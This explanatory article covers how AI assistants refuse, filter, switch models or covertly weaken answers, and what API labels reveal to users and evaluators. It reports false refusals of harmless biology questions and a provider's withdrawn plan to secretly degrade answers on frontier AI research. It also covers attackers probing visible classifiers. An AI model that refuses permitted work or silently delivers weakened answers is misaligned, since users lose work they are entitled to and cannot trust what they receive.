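# Letting users check whether an AI system withheld, filtered or was unsure of an answer

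## Why a missing answer is hard to interpret

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot are chat products built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to reply to what people type. They do not always give a full answer. An assistant may decline to explain how to pick a lock, say that it does not know who won last night's match, or write a short paragraph when the user expected a full page. When the system declines all or part of a request, the reply is called a *refusal*, whether the decision came from the model or a separate filter.

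Providers have sound reasons for building in refusals, because some information helps people do serious harm and an admission of ignorance is safer than an invented answer. But a user who gets no answer usually cannot tell why, and the sensible next step depends on the reason. If a filter blocked a student's question by mistake, the student can reword it or try a different product. If the model lacked the information, rewording wastes time and may even produce an invented answer, so the student should go to a library.

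### One question through six stages

Suppose a pharmacology student asks how tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, acts on nerves. Textbooks explain that it blocks the channels that let sodium into the nerve cell, so the nerve cannot fire. Between question and reply, the text can pass through six stages, though products differ in which stages they include and in what order. Most of the detail below comes from guides that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes for developers who build on its models. Other companies' products may work differently.

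The model usually receives a *system prompt* before the user's question. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines this as "an instruction or statement provided by a developer". The user normally never sees it. A homework app for schools might use it to keep the model from discussing poisons. The paper's examples include a maths tutor whose system prompt forbids full solutions. A pupil who demands one gets a friendly invitation to work through the problem together, with no hint that a rule exists.

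A system prompt can also make a model appear not to know an answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment on open models (models that anyone can download) with prompts that stated how confident a model should be before answering. Adding one line that specified a reply for abstaining and restricted the format raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. In that format, raising the stated confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A developer can therefore make a product say "I don't know" much more often by adding a single line, without changing what the model knows.

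The input classifier is next. A *classifier* is a separate program that scores a request or a reply and can block or redirect it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's classifiers sort blocked requests into five areas: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to copy the model's internal reasoning, and other policy breaches. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of the five. Some refusals have no category, and the blank is permanent. Software receives this information through the *API*, the interface that programs, rather than people in a chat window, use to send requests to a model. When a request is blocked before any output, the API returns a technically successful but empty response with a field set to "refusal", so a developer who checks only for errors will miss it.

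The pufferfish question could well be caught here. In July 2026, users posted screenshots in which Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model for the general public, refused to answer school biology questions, including how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* reports that the notice they saw described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". Screenshots from annoyed users don't show how often this happens, but they show the type of error, a *false refusal*, which is a refusal of a request that the provider's own rules allow.

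A blocked question can also cause refusals of later ones. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or reword the message that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. A student who asks about pufferfish and then about photosynthesis may therefore get a refusal to the second question because of the first.

A system can also use a *fallback*, which re-runs a blocked request on another, usually less capable, model. La Opinión's *Claude Fable 5 no responderá preguntas de biología básica* (2026) describes how, when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a flagged question in the chat brought up a notice and was then handed to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%. That figure comes from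 the company's own testing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Toxicology stayed among the subjects that go to another model, by then Opus 5, and the student cannot know in advance whether an undergraduate question about pufferfish counts as toxicology.

Two technical details make the choice of model harder to follow. After a handover through the API, Anthropic can send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies lack the marker that flags a handover, although the response record still names the model that wrote them. And if the fallback model is overloaded, the original refusal comes back instead, so the same question can get an answer at a quiet hour and a refusal at a busy one. (ChatGPT also switches models in some conversations.)

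If the question reaches the model, the reply depends partly on how the model was trained. Developers tune a model on pairs of requests and good replies, and some of those replies are refusals. This tuning can make the model too cautious. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, cites several experiments in which training on refusals had this effect, and one in which a small number of safety examples reduced harmful replies but too many made the model overly defensive. The model may also lack the fact it needs, which is unlikely for tetrodotoxin but quite likely for an obscure toxin described in a single paper. Or the provider may have made the model answer badly on certain subjects, so that the student receives a vague paragraph that looks like any other.

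Anthropic's guides disagree on whether software can recognise a refusal that the model wrote itself. According to the billing guide, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both arrive under the "refusal" field, but the streaming page describes the model's own refusals as standard text with no flag. The streaming page is probably the current one, since it covers newer models. If so, an app receives "I can't help with that" in the same form as an ordinary answer.

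An output classifier can then stop the reply while the model is still writing. Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial text. If the app shows text as it is written and has a fallback model, the second model continues from the partial text, and the student sees a single reply written by two models. If the app waits for the complete reply, the partial text disappears and the result looks like a refusal from the start.

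At the last stage, display, the user may see a message written by neither the model nor its maker, because Anthropic encourages developers to write their own friendly message for refusals. Labels can also change along the way. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a final refusal from Claude as "content_filter", while Anthropic's own label is "refusal".

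### Five causes, one sentence

Suppose the student ends up with "I can't help with that". The app's developer may have barred the subject in the system prompt. The input classifier may have blocked the question, and the app supplied the sentence. The model's training may have led it to decline. The output classifier may have cut off a good explanation halfway, and the app then replaced the fragment. Or the model may have had no answer and used a stock phrase.

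In the examples that von Recum and colleagues give for their categories, refusals use almost the same words for a developer's ban, an illegal act, a dangerous virus, copyrighted song lyrics and an erotic story. These examples are illustrations and don't measure how often this happens. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason stated in them. About 70% cited ethics, 6% the provider's rules and 1% inability, while 23% gave no reason. Older models gave a disproportionate share of the refusals without a reason (92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave none), so newer models do seem to explain themselves more. But every prompt was harmful, so the study didn't test cases like the pufferfish question, and the reason a reply states may not be the real one. In a further 2% of all cases, a safety filter blocked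 the request and no reply came back.

Users can learn little from the sentence on the screen about what happened in the system, so it helps to name the five states that recur in the rest of the discussion.

| State | What happened | What the student may see |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The model could have answered, but its training or instructions rule the answer out | A refusal, or a change of subject |
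| Filtered | A component outside the model, such as a classifier, stopped or cut the answer | A notice, a stock sentence, a fragment or nothing |
| Substituted | A different model from the one the student selected wrote the answer | A normal reply, with or without a notice |
| Covertly weakened | The provider made the answer worse on purpose and did not tell the student | A normal but poorer reply |
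| Uncertain | The model lacks the knowledge, and no rule is involved | "I don't know", a hedge or a refusal |

Withheld, filtered and unsure answers can overlap. For example, a filter may stop the first model's answer, and a second model may then withhold its own. A false refusal can be either a withheld answer or a filtered one.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

The distinction between what a model cannot answer and what it should not answer goes back to two taxonomies from 2024. In *The Art of Saying No*, Brahman and colleagues argued that unsafe requests are only one kind that a model should not comply with. Li and colleagues list the others as incomplete (the request leaves out something the model needs), unsupported (it goes beyond what the system can do), indeterminate (it has no settled answer) and humanizing (it treats the model as a person with its own life).

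Von Recum and colleagues explicitly divide refusals into "should not" and "cannot". The "should not" group covers developer bans, illegality, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy and content unsuitable for work. The "cannot" group covers missing modalities (a text model cannot draw), missing skill, false premises and the model's lack of personal opinions. It also includes four kinds of missing information: events after the training data ends, facts nobody knows, facts absent from the training data, and context the user did not supply. Of their 16 categories, the remaining two are for replies that are not refusals and for requests to transform the user's own material. The "cannot" group is therefore broader than the uncertain state, since a model that cannot play a song does not lack knowledge.

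They also tested whether people could apply the categories. Four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals, and all four chose the same single category for only 27% of them. The researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples, so ordinary refusals are probably easier to classify. Still, they attributed part of the disagreement to replies that gave no clear reason. The annotators could also read the system prompt where one existed, which the student with the pufferfish question cannot do.

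Wen and colleagues divide the "cannot" side again and arrive at three grounds for not answering: the question, the model's knowledge, and human values. For a question *x* and a draft reply *y*, *a(x)* measures how answerable the question is, *c(x, y)* how confident the model is in the draft, and *h(x, y)* how well question and draft fit human values, each from 0 to 1. The degree of refusal *r* is then:

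- *r(x, y)* = 1 if any of *a*, *c* or *h* equals 0
- *r(x, y)* = 0 if all of them equal 1
- *r(x, y)* = *M(a, c, h)* in every other case

*M* is whatever rule the designer picks to combine the three numbers, for example a weighted average. This is a design for an ideal system, and no product need work this way. But it shows exactly why the user has difficulty. *M* combines three numbers into one, so a user who sees only *r* = 1 cannot tell which of the three caused it.

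*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same three grounds and looks inside models for a "direction" for each, meaning a pattern of internal activity that pushes the model towards not answering. The directions partly overlap, which suggests that "cannot" and "should not" may not be fully separate even inside the model. Both von Recum and colleagues and Wen and colleagues also exclude replies that fail to answer without declining. That is reasonable for a study of refusals, but it means that neither scheme covers covertly weakened answers. Neither scheme covers answers substituted from another model either, because the categories describe grounds for refusing, not which model wrote the reply.

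### The trust gap

Users can check a false statement against other sources. If the assistant had told the student that tetrodotoxin dissolves nerves, the student could have found the mistake by checking a textbook. But an omission gives the user nothing to check. The reply "I can't help with that" makes no claim about pufferfish, and the provider has the facts that would explain it. This trust gap is widest when an answer has been covertly weakened, because the user doesn't know that something is missing.

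*Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) gives a user's account of this problem. Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise two public documents on the use of AI in the war in Gaza, citing "blocked content", while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries. The comparison showed that an answer was possible, but not why Copilot had refused. El Touny found that three of von Recum's categories fitted the refusal, all on the "should not" side, but could only infer them from outside. This is one person's experience with one subject, and it shows about as much as a determined user can find out by comparing products.

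Asking a model why it didn't answer may not reveal the reason either. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models chose an "Unknown" option on questions they could often have answered. Without that option, they got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked to explain their earlier abstentions, the same models attributed 94.6% to 100% of them to the question being unanswerable.

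There are four main positions on what to do about the gap. Some hold that the provider should label refused, filtered, substituted and uncertain answers, because only the provider can see which component acted. Others argue that some safeguards should stay hidden, because a notice also informs the people the safeguard is meant to stop. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 tested this argument in 2026. A third group wants the model to explain itself in the conversation, in words the user can question. A fourth group would rather not depend on the provider or the model, and wants outsiders and users to measure refusals by sending the same questions repeatedly and publishing the responses.

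## The case for labels from the provider

When an assistant gives no answer, only the provider can look up the reason. Its systems determine whether to block a request and which model writes the reply, so it can know both facts for every request. Everyone else has to infer them from the wording of replies or from repeated tests, which cover only the prompts sent. People who favour labels conclude that the provider should tell users what it knows about each request.

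A stated reason also helps the user choose what to do next. If a classifier suspected biological harm, another model will often answer the same question, so the student can switch. If the classifier thought the student wanted a copy of the model's internal reasoning, switching won't help. Anthropic recommends no other model for that case and advises rewording the request. A security engineer whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked may do better to apply for wider access. A user who sees only "I can't help with that" has to guess which of these to try.

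Visible labels also expose mistakes. In June 2026, a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the app handed the question to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The journalist could report the mistake because the app announced the switch. Without the announcement, the journalist would probably have read a sound answer and not noticed the switch.

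Anthropic adopted this position the same month, when it made a hidden Fable 5 safeguard visible and, as Fortune (2026) reported, apologised for hiding it. The company told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It also promised that its API would return a reason for every flagged request. Its documentation now shows in detail what a provider's label can contain.

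### A refusal, field by field

Software that sends a request to Claude gets back a structured record, with the text of the reply in one field and facts about the reply in others. The `stop_reason` field gives the reason the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values for this field. The value `end_turn` means the model finished normally. Two values mean it reached a length limit, and three concern tools or a stopping point the developer chose. The value `refusal` means a safety classifier intervened.

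A refusal also fills a field called `stop_details`, which is otherwise empty. Its `category` gives the policy area, and its `explanation` gives a sentence for people to read. Anthropic's sample explanation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The company advises developers to display the explanation but not to write software that depends on its exact wording, which may change. The sample only restates the category as a sentence, without identifying which part of the request led to the refusal.

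The category takes one of five values:

| Value | What the classifier suspects | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with malware or with exploiting software flaws | No |
| `bio` | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | An attempt to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
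| `general_harms` | Any other breach of the usage policy | No |

The last column adds information that the label lacks. Anthropic says it charges for blocks in the three categories where it measures few false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake). A developer can therefore infer that a `cyber` block is more likely to be a mistake than a `bio` block.

That inference may not hold for every user. The developer guide refers to low *volumes* of false positives, while the help pages for ordinary users refer to low *rates*. Few people ask detailed biology questions, so the total number of mistakes could be small even if biologists run into them often. LatchBio, which tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis, found that the safeguards still refused many biology queries, including benign ones. Those researchers would pay for the mistakenly blocked queries without getting an answer.

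### When another model answers

A developer who sets up a fallback in the API can let Anthropic choose the second model based on the category, or name up to three models to try in order. The record then includes a `fallback` block with the model that declined, the model that took over and the category that caused the switch. A separate `usage.iterations` list has an entry for each attempt.

Here is Anthropic's sample response, shortened and adapted to the pufferfish question:

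```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "fallback",
      "from": { "model": "claude-fable-5" },
      "to": { "model": "claude-opus-5" },
      "trigger": { "type": "refusal", "category": "bio" }
    },
    { "type": "text", "text": "Tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels..." }
  ],
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "stop_details": null,
  "usage": {
    "iterations": [
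      { "type": "message", "model": "claude-fable-5", "output_tokens": 0 },
      { "type": "fallback_message", "model": "claude-opus-5", "output_tokens": 264 }
    ]
  }
}
```

A developer could turn this into a notice for the student:

> Claude Fable 5 did not answer this question. An automatic safety check flagged it as possibly related to biological harm, which can also happen with harmless questions. Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, wrote the answer below.

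The developer has to check fields other than `stop_reason` and `stop_details` to write that notice. After the second model answers, `stop_reason` is `end_turn` and `stop_details` is empty, as they are after an ordinary reply, so software that checks only those two fields will treat a substituted answer as a normal one.

The list of attempts can also show how much the first model wrote. It gives a count of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, and the zero in the sample means that Fable 5 had written nothing when the block came. Even when the partial text of a cut-off answer disappears, its token count stays in the list, so a developer can see that the first model had begun to answer. When the switch happens mid-reply, the record opens with the name of the model the user selected, so an app that shows text as the model writes it will credit the wrong model if it reads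 only the opening.

### What the user of the Claude app sees

Users of Anthropic's own apps don't need to read these fields. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app shows a notice when it switches models and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. The model picker stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation. Users can switch back at any time, but Anthropic suggests editing the blocked message first because the same message can trigger another block.

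Users can also turn off automatic switching in the settings, under "Switch models when a message is flagged". The conversation then pauses when a message is blocked, and the user can edit the question or send it to a weaker model. Some users would rather get any answer quickly, while others chose a particular model for a reason and don't want a replacement. The API doesn't switch models by default, so a blocked request comes back as a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback.

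Anthropic says the notice explains that the model switched, but does not list the policy area among the notice's contents. An app user may therefore learn less than a developer who reads the `category` field. The user can still make a good guess from the help pages, which describe the kinds of request that lead to a switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sorts the classifiers into four groups: cybersecurity, biology, development of advanced language models, and "distillation" (training another model on Claude's outputs). None of the four corresponds to the API's `general_harms` category.

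Users who think a block was a mistake can press "Send feedback". Anthropic says that these reports help it narrow the safeguards, but it does not mention reviewing individual blocks or replying to the users who report them. Professionals have a stronger remedy in the company's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved applicants access with fewer restrictions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Anthropic had recently expanded both. The life sciences programme accepts organisations that do research, so a student with a homework question could not use it.

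### What the label leaves out

When a refusal comes without a category, the user has to guess the reason for it. In a July 2026 blog post, *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board*, the software vendor Caura.ai reported using Fable 5 through the API without a fallback and getting four refusals, all with an empty category, on basic biology questions: the difference between DNA and RNA, how a cell divides, mitosis versus meiosis, and how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works. Questions about the chemical formula of water and the atomic number of carbon got normal answers. Caura.ai could reasonably suspect the biology safeguards, but had no label to confirm it. The example shows that harmless questions can be refused with an empty category, but the sample is tiny and comes from a company promoting its own benchmark, so it can't show how often this happens.

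A larger gap is that refusals written by the model itself apparently reach the developer as ordinary text. So do an "I don't know" and a polite change of subject required by a system prompt, and none of the seven stop reasons distinguishes these cases. The fields therefore cover two of the five states, filtered and substituted answers. Withheld and uncertain answers look the same. The fields also have no value for a covertly weakened answer, and a provider that secretly weakened answers would have no reason to add one.

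A blank reply from Claude can mean a refusal or a finished turn. Claude sometimes ends its turn after two or three tokens and no text, typically after using a tool. The refusals that Caura.ai logged also had three tokens and no text. Only `stop_reason` distinguishes these refusals from finished turns, and many programs never show it. In Managed Agents, a separate Anthropic service for longer automated tasks, `stop_reason` can be `end_turn` even on a refused turn, and `stop_details` can be empty. Anthropic tells developers to check both fields.

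The fallback label can also disappear partway through a conversation, because later messages may go straight to the fallback model, and those replies have no `fallback` block. The developer can still detect the substitution from the list of attempts, which includes the fallback model but not the model the user selected. But the reply no longer gives the category that caused the original switch. An app that relies only on the `fallback` block for its notices would tell the user about the first switch but not that the weaker model was still answering later messages.

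The label also doesn't identify the text that caused the block. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory from earlier conversations, uploaded files, web search results and material from connected services. The student might ask an innocent question about nerves and get a biology block because a search returned a page on toxins. Rewording the question would not help, and the student could not tell why from the category. In LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 had opened a biological data file in 40% of the cases where it refused in the middle of an analysis. That is consistent with file contents triggering blocks, but LatchBio inferred only that the model was looking at the raw data before it stopped. Opening a file is also a normal early step in such work, so the data may not have caused the refusals.

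A provider could close several of these gaps by adding fields that mark every substituted reply in the same way and state whether the trigger came from the user's message, a file or a search result. Identifying the trigger more exactly might also help people get past the filter, which is one reason some people defend keeping certain safeguards secret. The model's own refusals are harder to label because no separate component makes the decision. Another program would have to read the reply and judge what kind of refusal it is, or the model would have to label its own text.

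### Labels at OpenAI and Microsoft

Replies from the API of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, can include an item of the type "refusal", separate from ordinary text. OpenAI's *Class ResponseOutputRefusal*, part of the documentation for a programming library, defines the item's content as "The refusal explanation from the model." Anthropic's format has no equivalent. The definition shows only that OpenAI's format has a place for refusals. A model could still decline in ordinary text, which software would treat as a normal answer.

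OpenAI labels filtered answers less specifically than Anthropic does. When a reply is incomplete, one field gives the reason but does not include a policy area. `content_filter` is one of four possible values, and the others cover length limits and intervention by a user or developer. Another field records whether the response came under standard access or one of two programmes for approved cybersecurity work, which could help explain why two customers got different results from the same question.

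Cybersecurity has its own error code, `cyber_policy`. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily suspend access to its most capable cyber models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the app's developer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one person after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. A user who asked nothing suspicious could then lose access because of another customer's questions, and the error code would still be `cyber_policy`.

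The code is also ambiguous for organisations whose data OpenAI does not retain, because it can mean either that a single request looked suspicious or that OpenAI has suspended access. The user needs to know which, because rewording may help with a single request but won't lift a suspension. Customers who think OpenAI has limited them by mistake can appeal by asking support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

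Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and adds its own content filter. Microsoft sorts filtered content by category and severity, and developers can adjust some of the settings. This makes it harder for users to find out why something was filtered, because the app's developer may have chosen how strict the filter is.

Two forum threads show how hard the resulting labels can be to interpret. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a developer using an OpenAI research model on Azure got incomplete replies, with "content filter" given as the reason. The developer found nothing objectionable in the files the model was searching and asked how to see what had triggered the filter. In the other thread, a customer had turned the filters off but still received "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" with the status "incomplete". Jha (2025),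 a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, replied that the model itself had likely refused. The word "likely" suggests that even a support moderator could not be sure of the cause from the label. Two threads can't show how common the problem is.

| Provider | What the API flags | What reason it gives | What reaches the app user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifier blocks and switches between models | One of five policy areas, or none | In Anthropic's own apps, a notice and the name of the model that answered; in other apps, whatever the developer shows |
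| OpenAI | Filtered replies, cybersecurity blocks and suspensions, and some of the model's own refusals | `content_filter`, `cyber_policy` or the model's own explanation | In apps built on the API, whatever the developer shows |
| Microsoft Azure | Replies that the content filter stopped | "Content filter"; the filter itself distinguishes categories and severity levels | In apps built on the service, whatever the developer shows |

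Anthropic gives the most useful account of a classifier block because it names the policy area rather than only reporting that a filter acted. OpenAI does better at labeling refusals by the model. None of the fields described here marks an answer that is missing because the model lacked the knowledge. In all three cases, people using another company's app see the label only if that company passes it on.

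### How evaluators used the labels

If Opus 4.8 wrote some of the answers in a test of Fable 5, the score reflected both models. Fable 5's labels let companies that test AI models measure how much this affected the score.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a combined index of ten tests, ran Fable 5 with fallback on and counted the fallback answers toward the model's score. It recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks across the index, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 2% on a test of realistic office work.

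Anthropic's own figure was fewer than 5% of sessions. This is consistent with the others, because a session is a whole visit by an ordinary user and few visits involve graduate-level biology. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output tokens in its tests of Fable 5.1. The earlier 8% was a share of tasks rather than of text, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether fallbacks became rarer.

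The 9% of questions flagged on Humanity's Last Exam probably didn't change the ranking. Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. If Opus answered the flagged questions about as well as the rest, counting them all as failures would lower Fable 5's score by roughly four points, and it would still rank higher. An evaluator could not have made even this rough check without labels.

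Vals AI, another testing company, used the labels more fully. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned on the fallback because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI also published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. About two fifths of the correct answers in the higher GPQA Diamond score therefore came with help from Opus 4.8.

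The higher GPQA score is close to what a person gets in the Claude app, where the switch happens automatically. The lower one is what a developer gets from the API without a fallback. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 itself would have done on the blocked questions, because it never answered them.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) applied the same method to the next version. A fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench, and counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. The percentages imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). The flagged tasks may simply have been harder, since the classifiers did not choose them at random, so the gap does not show that the safeguards kept users from a much better model.

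Evaluators had to work to get these figures. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had written what. Caura.ai's testing software reported 110 successful calls out of 110, because a refusal counts as a technically successful response, and the company discovered the blank answers only after running the questions again. In a later run the software counted six blanks, but their very low marks still went into Fable 5's average. The model finished third overall, 0.13 points behind the leader on a ten-point scale, although it had won more head-to-head comparisons than any other.

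Even carefully labelled scores go out of date quickly, because Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time. The August 2026 update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% was aimed at everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But when Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it said that a new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. For Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the company reported about 55% fewer blocks than for Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Those figures come from Anthropic's own early testing, and the company says the safeguards are as robust as before.

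## The case for keeping some safeguards hidden

Everyone who triggers a classifier gets the same label, including people trying to get past it. A label that tells a student their harmless question about pufferfish looked suspicious also tells someone seeking help with a weapon that their wording failed and another might work. Over many attempts, the labels show roughly what the classifier flags. Such probing is common enough that Anthropic charges for some refusals to disrupt "attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". A hidden safeguard reveals much less to an attacker, because a reply still arrives and a poor reply has many possible causes.

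Secrecy might also help innocent users. If attackers can find out where a classifier starts blocking, the provider has to leave a wide margin around the dangerous material, which blocks many harmless requests too. A hidden classifier can use a smaller margin. Anthropic argued this in a June 2026 statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company wrote that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", while invisible ones could be aimed more narrowly and shipped quickly with very few false positives.

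Fable 5's visible safeguards were broad. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of real-world command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of its trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, according to the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

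The remaining argument is that a hidden limit could slow competitors down for longer than a visible one. A company can choose whom it helps, and Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. But a notice repeating those terms won't stop people who ignore them, and they would learn from it that they need to change their approach. Anthropic also gave a safety reason, saying it might otherwise speed up other developers whose systems pose similar risks without similar safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was.

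### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Page 13 of its 319-page system card described a safeguard for requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips. Willison (2026) preserved the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

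For cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, users would see a notice and get an answer from another model. For frontier model development they would get neither. Fable 5 would still reply, but Anthropic would make it less effective by methods such as these:

- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees.
- A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity as it writes, to push the reply in a chosen direction.
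- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small add-on to it, so that the model behaves differently.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Although Anthropic had announced the policy, the safeguard would have covertly weakened answers. A customer who read page 13 could know that it existed, but not whether it had affected a particular reply.

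The objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to its visible cybersecurity and biology filters, even if they frustrated people. But he considered a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" misaligned by definition. He asked why AI research didn't have a visible classifier like the other subjects, and suspected that the hidden safeguard had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety.

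According to WinBuzzer, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote on 9 June that the policy "could silently damage all sorts of work", including some of his own, and might interest antitrust authorities. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a different complaint from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. Howard said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

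Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now pass visibly to Opus 4.8. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which is what one would expect from its argument for secrecy.

Anthropic published the revised card on 11 June. According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026), the company replaced its description of the hidden safeguard with a description of a classifier that triggers a fallback. The API now reports this fallback as it does any other. Anthropic also removed a footnote on the alignment of models running the earlier version, but kept a section on how that version might have affected the model's welfare.

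Some press reports, including WinBuzzer's, describe this as a dispute over distillation. The card as first published contradicts them, because it included distillation attempts among the cases with a visible fallback. The hidden safeguard could have affected people who weren't training anything on Claude's outputs, such as a university researcher asking for help with a fault in a training cluster.

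In a note added on 11 June, Lambert acknowledged that the reversal dealt with his main concern, but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. It did much less to address Howard's complaint, which was about who gets to use the best model for AI research. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### The welfare concerns

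Section 7.6 of the revised card covers the hidden safeguard's effects on the model rather than on users. Anthropic is uncertain about the moral status of language models and tracks signs of what it calls apparent distress. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, and these failures led to such signs. Anthropic then monitored the model's behaviour and internal activity, and found no increase in apparent distress from the version it launched.

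Anthropic also interviewed Claude models, after giving them internal documents about the design, to find out whether the safeguard went against the model's preferences. Mythos 5 raised several objections, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later version, which passes requests to another model, but still expressed some concerns. In separate interviews, it accepted steering for safety and research but was warier of broader uses.

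These interviews are weak evidence about what the model experiences, if it experiences anything, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value. But the reasoning failures suggest that it can be hard to weaken a model cleanly while it works, and that a provider aiming for a slightly less useful answer may get a confused one. The launched version may have avoided this, since Anthropic reported no rise in distress, but that finding doesn't measure the quality of the weakened answers.

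### How often a flag is right

Some harmless users will trigger a safeguard whether it is visible or hidden. The share of flagged requests that are harmless depends heavily on how rare risky requests are. If 1 request in 1,000 is risky, and a classifier catches 99% of the risky ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 91% of the requests it flags will be harmless.

Out of a million requests, 1,000 are risky and the classifier flags 990 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 9,990. Only 990 of the 10,980 flags are right, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are risky, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then:

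share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

About ten of every eleven people who see the notice have asked for nothing risky. The notice should therefore not sound accusatory, and "possibly related to biological harm" is about the strongest fair wording. Those ten people lose some time, but because the notice is visible, they can reword the question, use another model or report the mistake. Visible notices also benefit the provider. Users could post screenshots of the refused caterpillar question because a notice had appeared, and Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards within weeks.

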